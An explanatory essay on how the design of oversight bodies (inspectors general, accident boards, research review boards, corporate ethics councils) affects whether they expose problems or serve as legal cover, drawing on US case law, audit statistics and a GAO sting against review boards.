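# Which design features let an oversight body uncover problems, and which make it liability cover

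## Four kinds of oversight body and what it takes to uncover a problem

An oversight body is a person or group whose job is to check the conduct of an organisation that it does not run. Governments, universities and companies have set up many of them, often after a scandal or disaster. Some find and expose failures, while others become liability cover, meaning that their main effect, whatever their founders intended, is to protect the overseen organisation from legal or public blame. The difference depends partly on the people who hold the job, but much of it may depend on design: whether the overseer can get the records, who can dismiss the overseer, who funds the work, whether people who admit mistakes suffer for it, and whether anyone outside reads the findings. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the legislators who want to regulate them, now face the same design choices,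 and most of the available experience comes from older fields.

### The four bodies

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a government agency who audits and investigates it. The modern American office grew out of congressional investigations in the 1970s, which found widespread mismanagement and weak audit units at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Congress gave that department an inspector general in 1976 and created 12 such posts with the Inspector General Act of 1978. *Strengthening Government Watchdogs*, Hempowicz's testimony to Congress for the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes the reasoning of the time, that an administrator naturally tends "to be protective of the programs that he administers". *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts 70 inspectors general as of July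 2026. The president nominates half of them, subject to Senate confirmation, and the heads of the agencies they oversee appoint the other half. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an inspector general decides which investigations are necessary, has access to nearly all of the agency's records, and can subpoena documents from outsiders. (A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify, which a court can enforce.) When veterans were waiting too long for medical care, the inspector general for Veterans Affairs audited waiting times across a regional network, inspected a single hospital, and investigated individual employees accused of manipulating the figures. Inspectors general send their reports to both the head of the agency and Congress, but the agency can reject their recommendations.

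An accident investigation board is a public body that establishes why an accident happened and recommends changes, without assigning legal blame. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, vote on the probable cause of each major accident (NTSB, 2024). The board must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, so it cannot skip inconvenient ones, and the U.S. Code lets it subpoena witnesses and evidence. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, by the NTSB's own account, its investigators often have to ask whether one of that department's agencies helped cause the crash. The board cannot order anyone to change anything, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* points out. After an Army helicopter and an American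 Airlines jet collided in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) told Congress that its final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It was then up to Congress, the regulator and the military to act on them.

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. American federal rules require this approval for federally funded research and most drug and device trials, so universities and hospitals set up their own boards or hire a commercial one. Unlike an inspector general or an accident board, an IRB can block the work it oversees. It may approve a study, demand changes, reject it, or suspend it later. The institution's managers can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. Most of the board's work is reading researchers' own descriptions of what they plan to do, before the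 first volunteer enrols. The board answers to the institution, and serious problems must also be reported to federal regulators.

An ethics council is a panel that a company sets up to advise on or review the ethics of its products. It usually has no basis in statute. The company writes the terms, picks the members, decides which products they see and when, and can generally shut the panel down. Some councils only advise, while a few have had a say in whether a product goes ahead. They report to the executives or the board of directors, and the public learns their conclusions if the company lets them publish.

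| Body | Who creates it | What it may do | When it acts | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Legislature | Audit, investigate, subpoena documents, recommend | During and after | Agency head and legislature |
| Accident investigation board | Legislature | Investigate, subpoena witnesses and evidence, recommend | After | The public, and whoever must act on its recommendations |
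| Institutional review board | Research institution, under government rules | Approve, change, reject or suspend a study | Mainly before | Institution; regulators for serious problems |
| Ethics council | Company | Advise, sometimes block | When the company asks, usually before launch | Executives or directors |

### What counts as uncovering a problem

An oversight body uncovers a problem when it makes known a real failure that the overseen organisation had not disclosed. Much good oversight work falls outside this definition. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) coordinates the inspectors general, and the most striking item in its *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal 2025 is a health care fraud operation that led to charges against 324 people over schemes with intended losses above $14.6 billion. The operation was valuable policing,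 but it exposed the department's own conduct only indirectly, because the accused were doctors, nurse practitioners and others outside the department whom prosecutors suspect of stealing from its programmes.

A much smaller item in the same report fits the definition better, because the failure was the agency's. The inspector general for tax administration found about $55.6 million in possibly fraudulent refund cheques that went out because tax service employees had not followed the agency's procedures for checking identities.

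The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, is an intermediate case. Journalists were the first to expose a culture of harassment there, in the autumn of 2023. The inspector general opened an inquiry only afterwards, but it reported that senior officials had themselves behaved inappropriately. None of the five officials it examined still works there. Similarly, an aeroplane crash is already public when an accident board starts work, but the board can uncover the maintenance shortcut or ignored warning behind it.

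### The detection chain

Four things have to go right before a problem comes out. Someone has to look, obtain the evidence, recognise the problem in it, and report it. Call this the detection chain. As a formula:

P(exposed) = P(looked) × P(evidence obtained) × P(recognised) × P(reported)

Each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. For instance, P(recognised) is the chance that an overseer who already has the right documents understands what they show. The formula is therefore the chain rule of probability and does not assume that the steps are independent.

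Suppose a hypothetical overseer looks into half of all problem areas, gets the evidence 90% of the time, recognises the problem in 80% of those cases and reports 90% of the problems it recognises. The public then learns of 32% of problems (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32). If the overseen organisation starts withholding records and the chance of getting the evidence drops from 90% to 20%, the public learns of only 7%, even though the overseer's staff, budget and legal independence have not changed.

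A better overseer could not make up for the missing records. Even with unlimited time, perfect judgement and complete freedom to publish, so that every other step was certain to succeed, the chance of exposure would be 0.2, still well short of the original 0.32, because a product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor. Since the probabilities are multiplied, the same improvement also raises the chance of exposure most when it is made at the weakest step. With access at 0.2 and the other steps at their original probabilities, raising access by ten percentage points adds 3.6 points to the chance of exposure, whereas raising the chance of reporting by ten points, to certainty, adds 0.8.

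The four bodies tend to be weak at different steps. An accident board has little trouble with the first step because it starts from a crash, but it may never examine a dangerous practice that has not yet killed anyone. An IRB reviews every study submitted to it but sees mostly documents. An ethics council may depend on the company both for the cases it examines and for the evidence. Inspectors general have wide access but far too much to look at. In fiscal 2025, according to CIGIE, about 13,800 employees processed 825,027 hotline complaints and closed 15,916 investigations. Many of those complaints were presumably duplicates or trivial, but staff still had to choose which ones to pursue.

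Two things complicate the evidence. Problems can come out by other routes, such as a journalist or an employee who talks, and overseers often fail together. Two overseers who each have a 0.07 chance of uncovering a problem would have a combined chance of about 0.14 if their failures were independent. In practice the combined chance is often lower, because both need the same records from the same reluctant organisation.

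The other, more serious complication is that overseen organisations adapt. Managers who know that somebody will read their e-mail can telephone instead. Most inspectors general cannot compel former officials to testify, and Hempowicz describes how officials under investigation take advantage of this by retiring or resigning before the interview. Overseers adapt too. One who expects a refusal, or expects to lose the job over an unwelcome report, may decide not to open the inquiry, so a weakness late in the chain can also make the first step less likely. Organisations also sometimes respond by fixing problems before the auditor arrives. Improving the oversight can therefore change both the probabilities in the chain and the number of problems.

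### Why counts of findings and savings mislead

The number of problems an oversight body finds is a poor measure of how well it works. The count equals the number of problems that exist multiplied by the chance of exposing each one, and an outsider usually knows neither. Seven findings might mean a hundred problems and an overseer that misses nearly all of them (the 0.07 case above), or about twenty-two problems and a fairly good overseer (the 0.32 case). Deterrence makes the count even harder to interpret. Suppose the overseer regains access to records, the chance of exposure returns to 0.32, and the organisation, now expecting to be caught, cuts its problems from a hundred to twenty. Findings fall from seven to six, and anyone who read only the annual totals would conclude that the overseer had got slightly worse.

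Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, reported that the inspectors general of US cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. These declines alone do not show whether the departments behaved better or oversight weakened. Weaker oversight is the more likely explanation here, because the president removed 18 inspectors general early in 2025 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, budget and staff cuts appear to have affected at least some of the offices.

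Counts also depend on how the work is divided. POGO's *Rating the Watchdogs* notes that an office can split one audit in two and report twice as many. A year-long study of a major programme also counts the same as a routine compliance check. Hempowicz argues that the 22 items the law requires inspectors general to report push them towards work that is easy to finish. The Partnership for Public Service criticises their reviews for dwelling too much on outputs, such as how many people attended a job training course, when it would be more useful to ask how many got a job and kept it.

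Inspectors general often cite the money they save, but this measure is less firm than it looks because the totals include money that may never be saved or collected. In fiscal 2020 they claimed $17 in savings for every dollar spent on them, a figure that Hempowicz, who supports them, calls self-reported. CIGIE gives the same ratio for fiscal 2025, with potential savings of $65.6 billion on a combined budget of about $3.9 billion. About $45 billion of those savings comes from audit recommendations, which concern either "questioned costs" (spending that the auditors challenge) or "funds to be put to better use" (money that the agency could save if it took the advice). The agency may disagree, or agree and do nothing. The remaining $20.6 billion consists of voluntary repayments and of fines, restitution and settlements from criminal and civil cases, including court-ordered sums that may not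 have been collected.

Each inspector general also decides how to calculate the return, according to POGO, so one may credit an audit with one year of reduced waste and another with five. If the saving is steady, the second office reports five times as much for the same audit. Some results may also appear in more than one office's totals. CIGIE says this can happen with audits by the Defense Contract Audit Agency, though it tries to remove duplicates from its investigation figures. *Validity and Comparability of Quantitative Data*, a 1982 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, had already found double counting and a lack of standard definitions in the first two summary reports on the inspectors general. It also doubted the claim of $2.1 billion saved in six months.

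The totals also vary too much to be a good measure of the quality of oversight. Adding up the categories in CIGIE's ten-year tables gives about $41 billion in fiscal 2019, $93 billion in fiscal 2023 and $66 billion in fiscal 2025. Pandemic spending may account for some of the rise and fall, but changes in inspectors general's skill or agencies' wastefulness are unlikely to explain swings that large. Successful criminal prosecutions fell from 5,644 to 4,318 between 2019 and 2023, even as claimed savings rose sharply. Johnson and Newcomer, in *Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement*, cite 3,828 audit and evaluation reports and $54.6 billion in savings and recoveries for fiscal 2017. By fiscal 2025 the number of reports had dropped by almost half, to 1,999, while claimed savings had risen by a fifth. The figures could be used to argue either that oversight had collapsed or that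 it had never been better, though some of the divergence could reflect a change in what the offices count.

The savings may still be real. Johnson and Newcomer say that the measures miss some of what inspectors general achieve and that some measures may overstate it, and both points seem right. A report that stops a hospital from harming patients, for example, may save no money. But overseers calculate their own dollar figures, mostly from advice that agencies have not yet taken, so these figures can't establish whether a particular design feature helps uncover problems. IRBs don't have even a disputed figure of this kind, since nobody has established how well they protect research participants.

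### Which evidence deserves most weight

A better test needs a measure of problems that does not come from the overseer under study. For example, a second team can re-inspect the same site, or a later trial can reveal documents that the first overseer missed. The test also needs a comparison, and the kind of comparison determines how strong the evidence is.

The first type of evidence is the randomised experiment, in which researchers assign a design feature by lottery. The organisations that get the feature and those that don't should be alike on average in everything else, including how many problems they had to begin with, so any difference in outcomes can be attributed to the feature. Only a few such experiments exist, chiefly on auditors, where researchers have been able to vary who pays the auditor or who faces an audit. Findings about auditors of factories or town halls may not apply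 to an overseer inside a company with better lawyers and less familiar technology. Null results can also mislead. If one step in the detection chain almost never happens where the experiment runs, strengthening another step will appear to do nothing, even though it would matter a great deal elsewhere.

Statistical comparisons rank second. They compare many bodies that have a feature with many that don't, or the same bodies before and after a change in the law. They cover far more than experiments do, but design features aren't assigned at random. A legislature that protects its overseers from dismissal may also fund them properly and read their reports, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each statistically. When the outcome is a count of findings, the comparison also has all the problems of such counts.

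Case comparisons are the weakest of the three and by far the most common, particularly for ethics councils and AI. A well-documented case can show that a mechanism is real, for example that an overseer missed a problem because the company withheld a particular document, but not how often this happens. The available cases are also a skewed sample, because people can only write about failures that come to light. If an overseer misses a problem and nobody else finds it, there is no case to study and the overseer's record looks clean.

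## What liability cover means and how it works

An oversight body is liability cover if its main effect is to help the organisation escape blame by letting it say that somebody was checking. Judging this means comparing how much blame the organisation escapes with how many problems the body exposes or prevents. The definition deliberately leaves out motive because founders often disagree about what they want, few of them write down a bad reason, and a committee can shield a company without anyone having planned it.

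Honest failure, public relations and capture can each resemble liability cover, but they differ from it. An accident board that examines wreckage for a year and can't establish the cause has failed honestly, and its attempt doesn't protect the airline from a lawsuit. A company's advertisements about its values are public relations, and nobody can offer them as proof of oversight because nobody claims that they check anything. A captured body used to find problems, until the organisation it oversees won over or replaced its members. It may end up as cover, but new members and longer terms might fix it, while a body that never had a right to the records needs a new charter.

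A body can be liability cover even if its founders meant well. Suppose executives sincerely respond to a scandal by appointing a committee of respected outsiders, but don't think to give it any right to documents. If critics then relent and the company's lawyers start to cite the committee in court, it is cover. It is useless, but not cover, if nobody outside gives the company any credit for it. Cynical founders can also create a body that isn't cover. If they appoint a retired judge for her reputation, but she takes her terms of reference literally, interviews the staff and publishes what she finds, her panel is not cover, at least so far. The founders' motives still help to predict what happens next, because executives who wanted a panel that stayed quiet may well close it once it publishes its findings.

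### Why an organisation might prefer a body that finds little

There is an argument for expecting cover to be common, even among organisations that nobody would call corrupt:

1. Law or public opinion rewards an organisation for having an oversight body.
2. The reward does not depend on what the body finds.
3. Findings give the organisation knowledge of its problems, and knowledge creates liability.
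4. So an organisation gains most from a body that exists and finds little.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because finding a problem early can also save money. Suppose that admitting and repairing a problem now would cost the organisation F. If the body misses it, the problem comes out some other way with probability q, and then costs D. Let ΔR be whatever extra reward the organisation earns for a body that searches well, over and above the reward for having one at all. Finding the problem pays if

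F < qD + ΔR

If courts and the public ignore the quality of the search, ΔR is zero. A problem that costs $10 million to admit now and $50 million later is then worth finding only if it has more than a 20% chance of coming out anyway. An airline has good reason to look for cracks in a wing, since a crash is hard to hide. An employer has less reason to look for bias in promotions, because each rejected employee sees only her own case. The value of early warning is therefore a good objection only for harms that are likely to come out anyway. Even then, it is weaker if the people who decide whether to search won't pay for the harm. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that managers may enjoy the benefits of misconduct while bearing few of the losses.

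Most executives are probably less calculating than this account suggests, and Krawiec herself grants that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. But according to older work in sociology, organisations can create cover without scheming. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival by doing so. When the expected structure doesn't match the daily work, close inspection would put the mismatch on record. The organisation therefore "decouples" the two, keeping the structure in place while the work goes on as before and inspection becomes a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan thought that this arrangement depends on good faith, with staff and outsiders assuming that the structure works and politely overlooking signs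 that it doesn't.

They also expected decoupling mostly where output is hard to judge. They observed that a customer can inspect a car, but that discrediting a high school graduate is much harder. In the terms used above, q is high for a defective car and low for a poor education. Their article illustrates a theory with examples from schools and hospitals, so it does not show how common ceremonial inspection is.

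### What courts give credit for

American law rewards organisations for checking themselves. Krawiec lists environmental, tort, employment discrimination, corporate, securities and health care law as fields in which a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that it had an "effective" compliance structure, such as a conduct code or an internal compliance programme. Most such structures are not strictly oversight bodies, but companies use both in court as evidence that somebody was checking.

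The best-known example comes from two harassment cases that the Supreme Court decided in 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. When a supervisor creates a hostile working environment without the employer's knowledge, the employer is liable unless it proves both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm. The employer cannot use this defence if the supervisor dismissed or demoted the victim.

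The Court meant the defence to require more than a written policy. It described the law's aim as encouraging "the creation of antiharassment policies and effective grievance mechanisms", and it refused the defence to Boca Raton. The city had an anti-harassment policy but had never distributed it to its lifeguards, one of whom was suing. The policy also did not assure employees that they could complain to someone other than the harasser.

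Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, examined whether lower courts look as closely. Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how judges treated 45 types of structure, including grievance procedures, anti-discrimination policies and formal evaluations. The researchers counted a judge as "deferring" if the judge took a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. District court judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30% of opinions. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the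 ruling depended on something unobservable, such as an employer's intent.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy told the plaintiff to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. It also had no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged the reporting defect but still found for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". Two years earlier, the same kind of defect had counted against Boca Raton in court.

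Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then asked whether plaintiffs were more likely to lose when judges deferred to employers' structures. Each structure to which a judge deferred cut the plaintiff's odds of even a partial victory by about two-thirds. For a plaintiff with the sample's average chance of 43%, one such structure would lower that chance to about 20%. A structure that the judge had examined and approved cut the odds by about 70%, so an employer gained almost as much from one the judge had not examined.

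In the same data, judges scrutinised slightly more structures than they deferred to (0.42 per opinion against 0.40) and found nearly half of the scrutinised ones inadequate. Employees did far better in those cases. So the objection that courts test effectiveness is partly right, and ΔR is not zero. But nearly half of the structures judges deferred to would also have failed scrutiny if they were no better than the scrutinised ones. They may have been somewhat better, since judges presumably look hardest at structures that already seem suspect.

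The link between judges' deference and employees' defeat also does not prove that one causes the other. A judge who has already decided for the employer might mention the grievance procedure only to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues have some evidence against this. The link holds among opinions by the same judge, and it is stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favour employees more. It is also just as strong in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a discrimination case without trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. However, the sample has unavoidable limits. Most complaints never produce a written opinion, and the data stop a year after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, too early to show how those rulings affected the rate of deference.

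Members of the public, like judges, may give an organisation credit merely for having diversity structures. Krieger and colleagues describe 2013 experiments by Kaiser and colleagues in which white and male participants read about hypothetical organisations. Participants judged an organisation fairer to women and minorities if its description mentioned diversity structures, even when other facts showed that it had disadvantaged those groups.

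Krawiec thinks even a careful court would struggle to tell an effective compliance programme from an imitation, because the outward signs are easy to copy and the court sees the programme only after something has gone wrong. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which reduce penalties for convicted companies with effective programmes, failing to detect the offence does not in itself prove a programme ineffective. The rule is sensible, since no programme catches everything, but it leaves the court to judge mainly by design and effort. Krawiec predicts that companies that profit from misconduct will copy the signs and continue the misconduct, while honest companies will have to buy the same expensive apparatus because they can't risk being without it.

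Company directors' duty of oversight follows a similar pattern. In its 1996 *Caremark* decision, a Delaware court held that directors must judge in good faith that the company's reporting system is adequate "in concept and design". It would hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure", such as never trying to set up a system. That standard is easy to meet, but Krawiec reports an argument that boards, encouraged by their lawyers, have overestimated the risk of liability. If so, lawyers could sell boards a lot of protection against a small risk.

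Delaware's Supreme Court demanded somewhat more of boards in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The directors pointed to sanitation manuals and regulatory inspections. But according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, and warnings had reached managers but never the directors. The court ruled that compliance routines lower down in the company did not amount to oversight by the board. Since *Marchand*, directors are more exposed to lawsuits if the board has no system of its own for monitoring a central risk, though they still have a strong defence if it set one up in good faith and the system missed something.

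### When knowing is worse than not knowing

The claim that findings create liability has a firm basis in law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they have a reporting system and consciously ignore its warnings. Once a warning reaches the board, the directors must therefore act on it or risk a lawsuit they would not have faced had they never heard it.

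An employer is liable for harassment between co-workers if it knew *or should have known* about it and negligently failed to correct it. The words "should have known" are meant to stop employers from escaping liability by ignoring harassment. However, a company's complaint procedure can in effect determine what counts as its knowledge. In *Madray v. Publix Supermarkets* (2000), an employee had complained informally to three managers. The appeals court held that the company did not legally know about the harassment because she had not used the channels named in its well-publicised policy.

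Safe harbours can create the same incentive. A safe harbour is a rule that shields an organisation from liability if it has followed a stated procedure, and some proposed AI laws include one. (The bar on using accident reports in court is different because it excludes only the document, and the airline can still be sued on other evidence.) In American securities law, for example, regulators can suspend a brokerage that fails to supervise its staff, but a supervisor is protected if the firm has procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect violations, and the supervisor has carried them out "without reasonable cause to believe" that people were ignoring them. A supervisor who does nothing about a warning rightly loses this protection. But because a supervisor who never receives a warning keeps it, the rule works well only if the procedures make warnings hard to avoid.

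Attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps communications between a client and its lawyer confidential, lets organisations learn about a problem without telling anyone else. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to an internal inquiry in which a drug company's lawyers had questioned managers about payments to foreign officials. Privilege probably makes people more candid in some inquiries. It covers only the communications, so outside investigators can still ask the same managers about the same facts, but they have to know what to ask. In the detection chain, privilege may help an organisation obtain the evidence and recognise the problem, while making it less likely that anyone reports it outside.

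An organisation usually cannot rely on its lawyer's investigation as a defence and also keep that investigation privileged. In *Harding v. Dana Transport* (1996), a federal court ruled that an employer that did so had given up the privilege. But an employer can show that it has a complaints committee without disclosing any legal advice about what the committee found, so it risks less by citing the committee's existence in court than by citing its findings.

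### Whether the structures change anything

A committee set up entirely for legal protection might still work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, tested whether such structures work, using the annual workforce figures that 708 private workplaces reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. They surveyed the same workplaces about when each diversity programme began and estimated how the make-up of management changed afterwards, controlling for fixed differences between workplaces, for labour markets and for many other factors.

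| Structure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

*Change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group after a workplace adopts the structure, as estimated by Kalev and colleagues.*

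The structures that made particular people responsible for progress worked best. The gains were small in absolute terms. At the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to an estimated 1.8%. Training had no useful effect on average, although it did better where a committee, staff or plan also made someone responsible. Its popularity fits the theory of liability cover well. *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018) reports that by 2005, 65% of large firms offered training and corporate lawyers recommended it as a legal defence, despite decades of studies suggesting that it does not change behaviour.

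Outside pressure also mattered, but only when someone enforced the rules. Companies that became federal contractors, and so came under affirmative action rules, showed no general improvement. Compliance reviews by federal officials were followed by more white women and black men in management, and discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups.

This is good statistical evidence, but workplaces chose their own programmes, and those that set up committees may have been about to improve anyway. Kalev and colleagues re-ran the analysis using only workplaces that had adopted a given programme at some point, and got similar results, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The outcome also isn't a direct measure of oversight, since a committee can help more women into management without ever exposing a case of discrimination. Still, the results count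 against the most cynical view, that every internal structure is just for show.

### Signs of cover

Nobody can observe how much blame an organisation would have suffered without its oversight body, so outsiders have to rely on signs. Probably the most informative is how the organisation responded to the body's last adverse finding. The body did its job if the organisation changed the practice in question. If the organisation kept the practice and narrowed the body's remit, cut its budget or replaced its members, the body is liability cover or will soon become it. There are innocent explanations, such as a finding that was wrong, but an organisation with a good rebuttal can usually publish it.

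Another sign of liability cover is that lawyers and press officers cite the body's existence, while the managers who run the work can't name anything they changed on its advice. This suggests that the organisation values the body mainly as a defence. A complaint procedure can also keep the organisation from learning about problems while letting it prove that a procedure exists. This happens when complaints go through the accused person, as in *Leopold*, or when a complaint to the wrong manager doesn't count, as in *Madray*. It is also a bad sign if no named person has to act on findings, or if the organisation counts meetings held and staff trained but never checks whether the problem got smaller.

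Some oversight bodies have never made an adverse finding. Suppose, for illustration, that in a troubled organisation a working body would make at least one adverse finding in half of all years, while a body that serves as liability cover would do so in only 5% of years. If the years are independent, five years without a finding are about 25 times as likely with liability cover as with a working body (0.95⁵ ÷ 0.5⁵). A lack of findings proves nothing if the organisation had no problems, so the test needs years in which journalists, courts or former employees exposed something the body should have caught.

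## Institutional review boards and the limits of approving plans in advance

Institutional review boards mostly do prospective review, which means they judge a written plan and decide whether the work may go ahead. An investigation instead uses records, witnesses and physical evidence to establish what people did. Prospective reviewers can prevent harm, but they can only catch problems that show in the plan.

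A death in a Texas drug trial in 2002 involved two problems, only one of which the review board could have found by reading documents. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress for the audit agency GAO, describes a 47-year-old man who died after 22 days of fever and other severe symptoms while taking an experimental antipsychotic. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board did not make sure that volunteers were told about them. Comparing the label with the consent form would have exposed the omission. The lead researcher also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no American medical licence. No protocol would have mentioned this, so somebody had to visit the clinic or question the staff to discover it.

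### What a board sees

A researcher first sends the board a protocol (the detailed plan of the study), the consent form and supporting documents. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. A majority must meet to discuss any study with more than minimal risk, but one experienced member can approve many low-risk studies alone. Reviewers ask whether the risks are as small as possible and reasonable given the likely benefits, whether subjects are chosen fairly, and whether volunteers will learn enough to give informed consent. After approval, the board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and the researcher must report unexpected problems and ask before changing the plan.

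The board depends on the researcher's account at nearly every step:

| Step | What the board usually has | What it cannot tell from this |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Protocol and researcher's CV | Whether earlier tests took place and the credentials are genuine |
| Consent | Wording of the form | What staff say to volunteers |
| Changes to the plan | Researcher's request | Changes that nobody mentioned |
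| Continuing review | Researcher's progress report | Whether the report is complete |
| Unexpected problems | Report from the researcher or sponsor | Injuries that nobody reported |

Some boards also visit research sites. For *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO questioned 11 organisations that run boards, and ten said they would visit a site, or ask their institution to, after a complaint. Four of the five boards attached to an institution had routine visits, but only two of the six independent boards did. Another two independent boards said they expected the study's sponsor to monitor the sites and report violations. GAO did not choose the 11 at random, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. None of the four institutional boards with routine visits made them when reviewing a study for another institution, and such remote review is becoming more common. Since 2020, federal rules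 have required a single board for much government-funded research that involves several institutions.

### The undercover test of 2009

In 2008 and 2009, GAO tested how boards would handle a plan that nobody should approve. According to Kutz, its investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. They wrote a vague protocol using material from the internet, and forged a CV and a medical licence. The device resembled several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally has to approve trials of such devices itself. The investigators sent the protocol to three real independent boards, which they picked because their initial paperwork looked lighter than other boards' paperwork.

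Two boards saw that something was badly wrong with the proposal. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and one of its members later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators stopped seeking approval from both boards because they didn't know enough to invent answers.

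ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the third board as Coast IRB of Colorado. Coast asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read, then approved the study unanimously. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and Coast's members skipped any further risk assessment on that basis. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

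All three boards had much the same documents, so Coast's main failure in the detection chain was not recognising the problem. But none of the boards questioned the forged CV or licence, and all dealt with the company only by e-mail or fax. A fraudster who could invent plausible animal data might have got further with the two careful boards.

Three boards are also a tiny sample. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, one approval in three attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true approval rate. The test shows that a working board could approve a dangerous, fictitious proposal, but it provides almost no evidence about how many boards would.

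The investigators also set up a fake board, with a mailbox for an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the fake board. Before a research organisation can receive federal money, it must also file an "assurance" that it will follow ethical rules. HHS approved one from the fake device company, which had named the fake board as its reviewer. HHS officials said they did not check whether such filings were true, and that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

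Relias Media's *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* reports that officials responded that a fictitious body would struggle to win federal research funds in open competition, and that GAO had not tried. This is a fair point about public money, but a company that pays for its own trials doesn't need federal funds.

Coast had advertised a 48-hour turnaround and offered new customers a coupon for a free review, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*. CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* reports Coast's claim that it discovered the fraud in March 2009 and fulfilled its duty to report unlawful conduct. The FDA sent Coast a warning letter in April. Coast agreed to stop taking on new FDA-regulated studies and enrolling new volunteers in existing ones, and it later closed. HHS added a disclaimer to its website saying that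 registration did not mean anyone had evaluated a board's competence.

### Who checks the boards

The United States has about 2,300 boards, run by about 1,800 organisations. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), a small part of HHS, oversees those that review research funded by the department, and the FDA oversees those that review trials of drugs and medical devices. Many boards answer to both. When GAO examined the two agencies, OHRP was aiming for three or four routine inspections a year. It completed one in 2018, one in 2019 and none in 2020 or 2021. The FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year between 2010 and 2021.

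The FDA found grounds for regulatory action in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine ones. The thresholds differ because the FDA has a middle category for objectionable practices that do not justify regulatory action, and OHRP's figure rests on only 29 inspections. But OHRP's inspections are also much more thorough. It sends eight to ten people, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and sit in on one or two board meetings, whereas an FDA inspection may involve one person and no more than three protocols. This difference in effort probably explains some of the gap, so the FDA's low figure is not very reassuring.

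Both agencies inspect boards for compliance with the rules, but neither has assessed whether boards protect people. The most common failings in the FDA's letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. In 1998, the health department's inspector general called for work on better performance measures. GAO concluded that there is no validated measure of how well boards protect people, citing four reviews, from Abbott and Grady's in 2011 to one by Fernandez Lynch and colleagues in 2020.

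Such a measure would be hard to design, because a board can approve a reasonable risk that ends in injury or an unreasonable one that doesn't. Even the regulator has had trouble saying what a board should have done. In 2013, OHRP faulted the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham over a trial of oxygen levels for premature babies, because the consent forms had left out foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in one group. It then put enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as "reasonably foreseeable", and it still hadn't finished that guidance ten years later.

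### The government's answer

GAO recommended that HHS bring together researchers, boards, volunteers and others to find ways to measure the boards' effectiveness. It suggested peer audits, surveys of participants and mock protocols. OHRP put the question to the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of outside experts.

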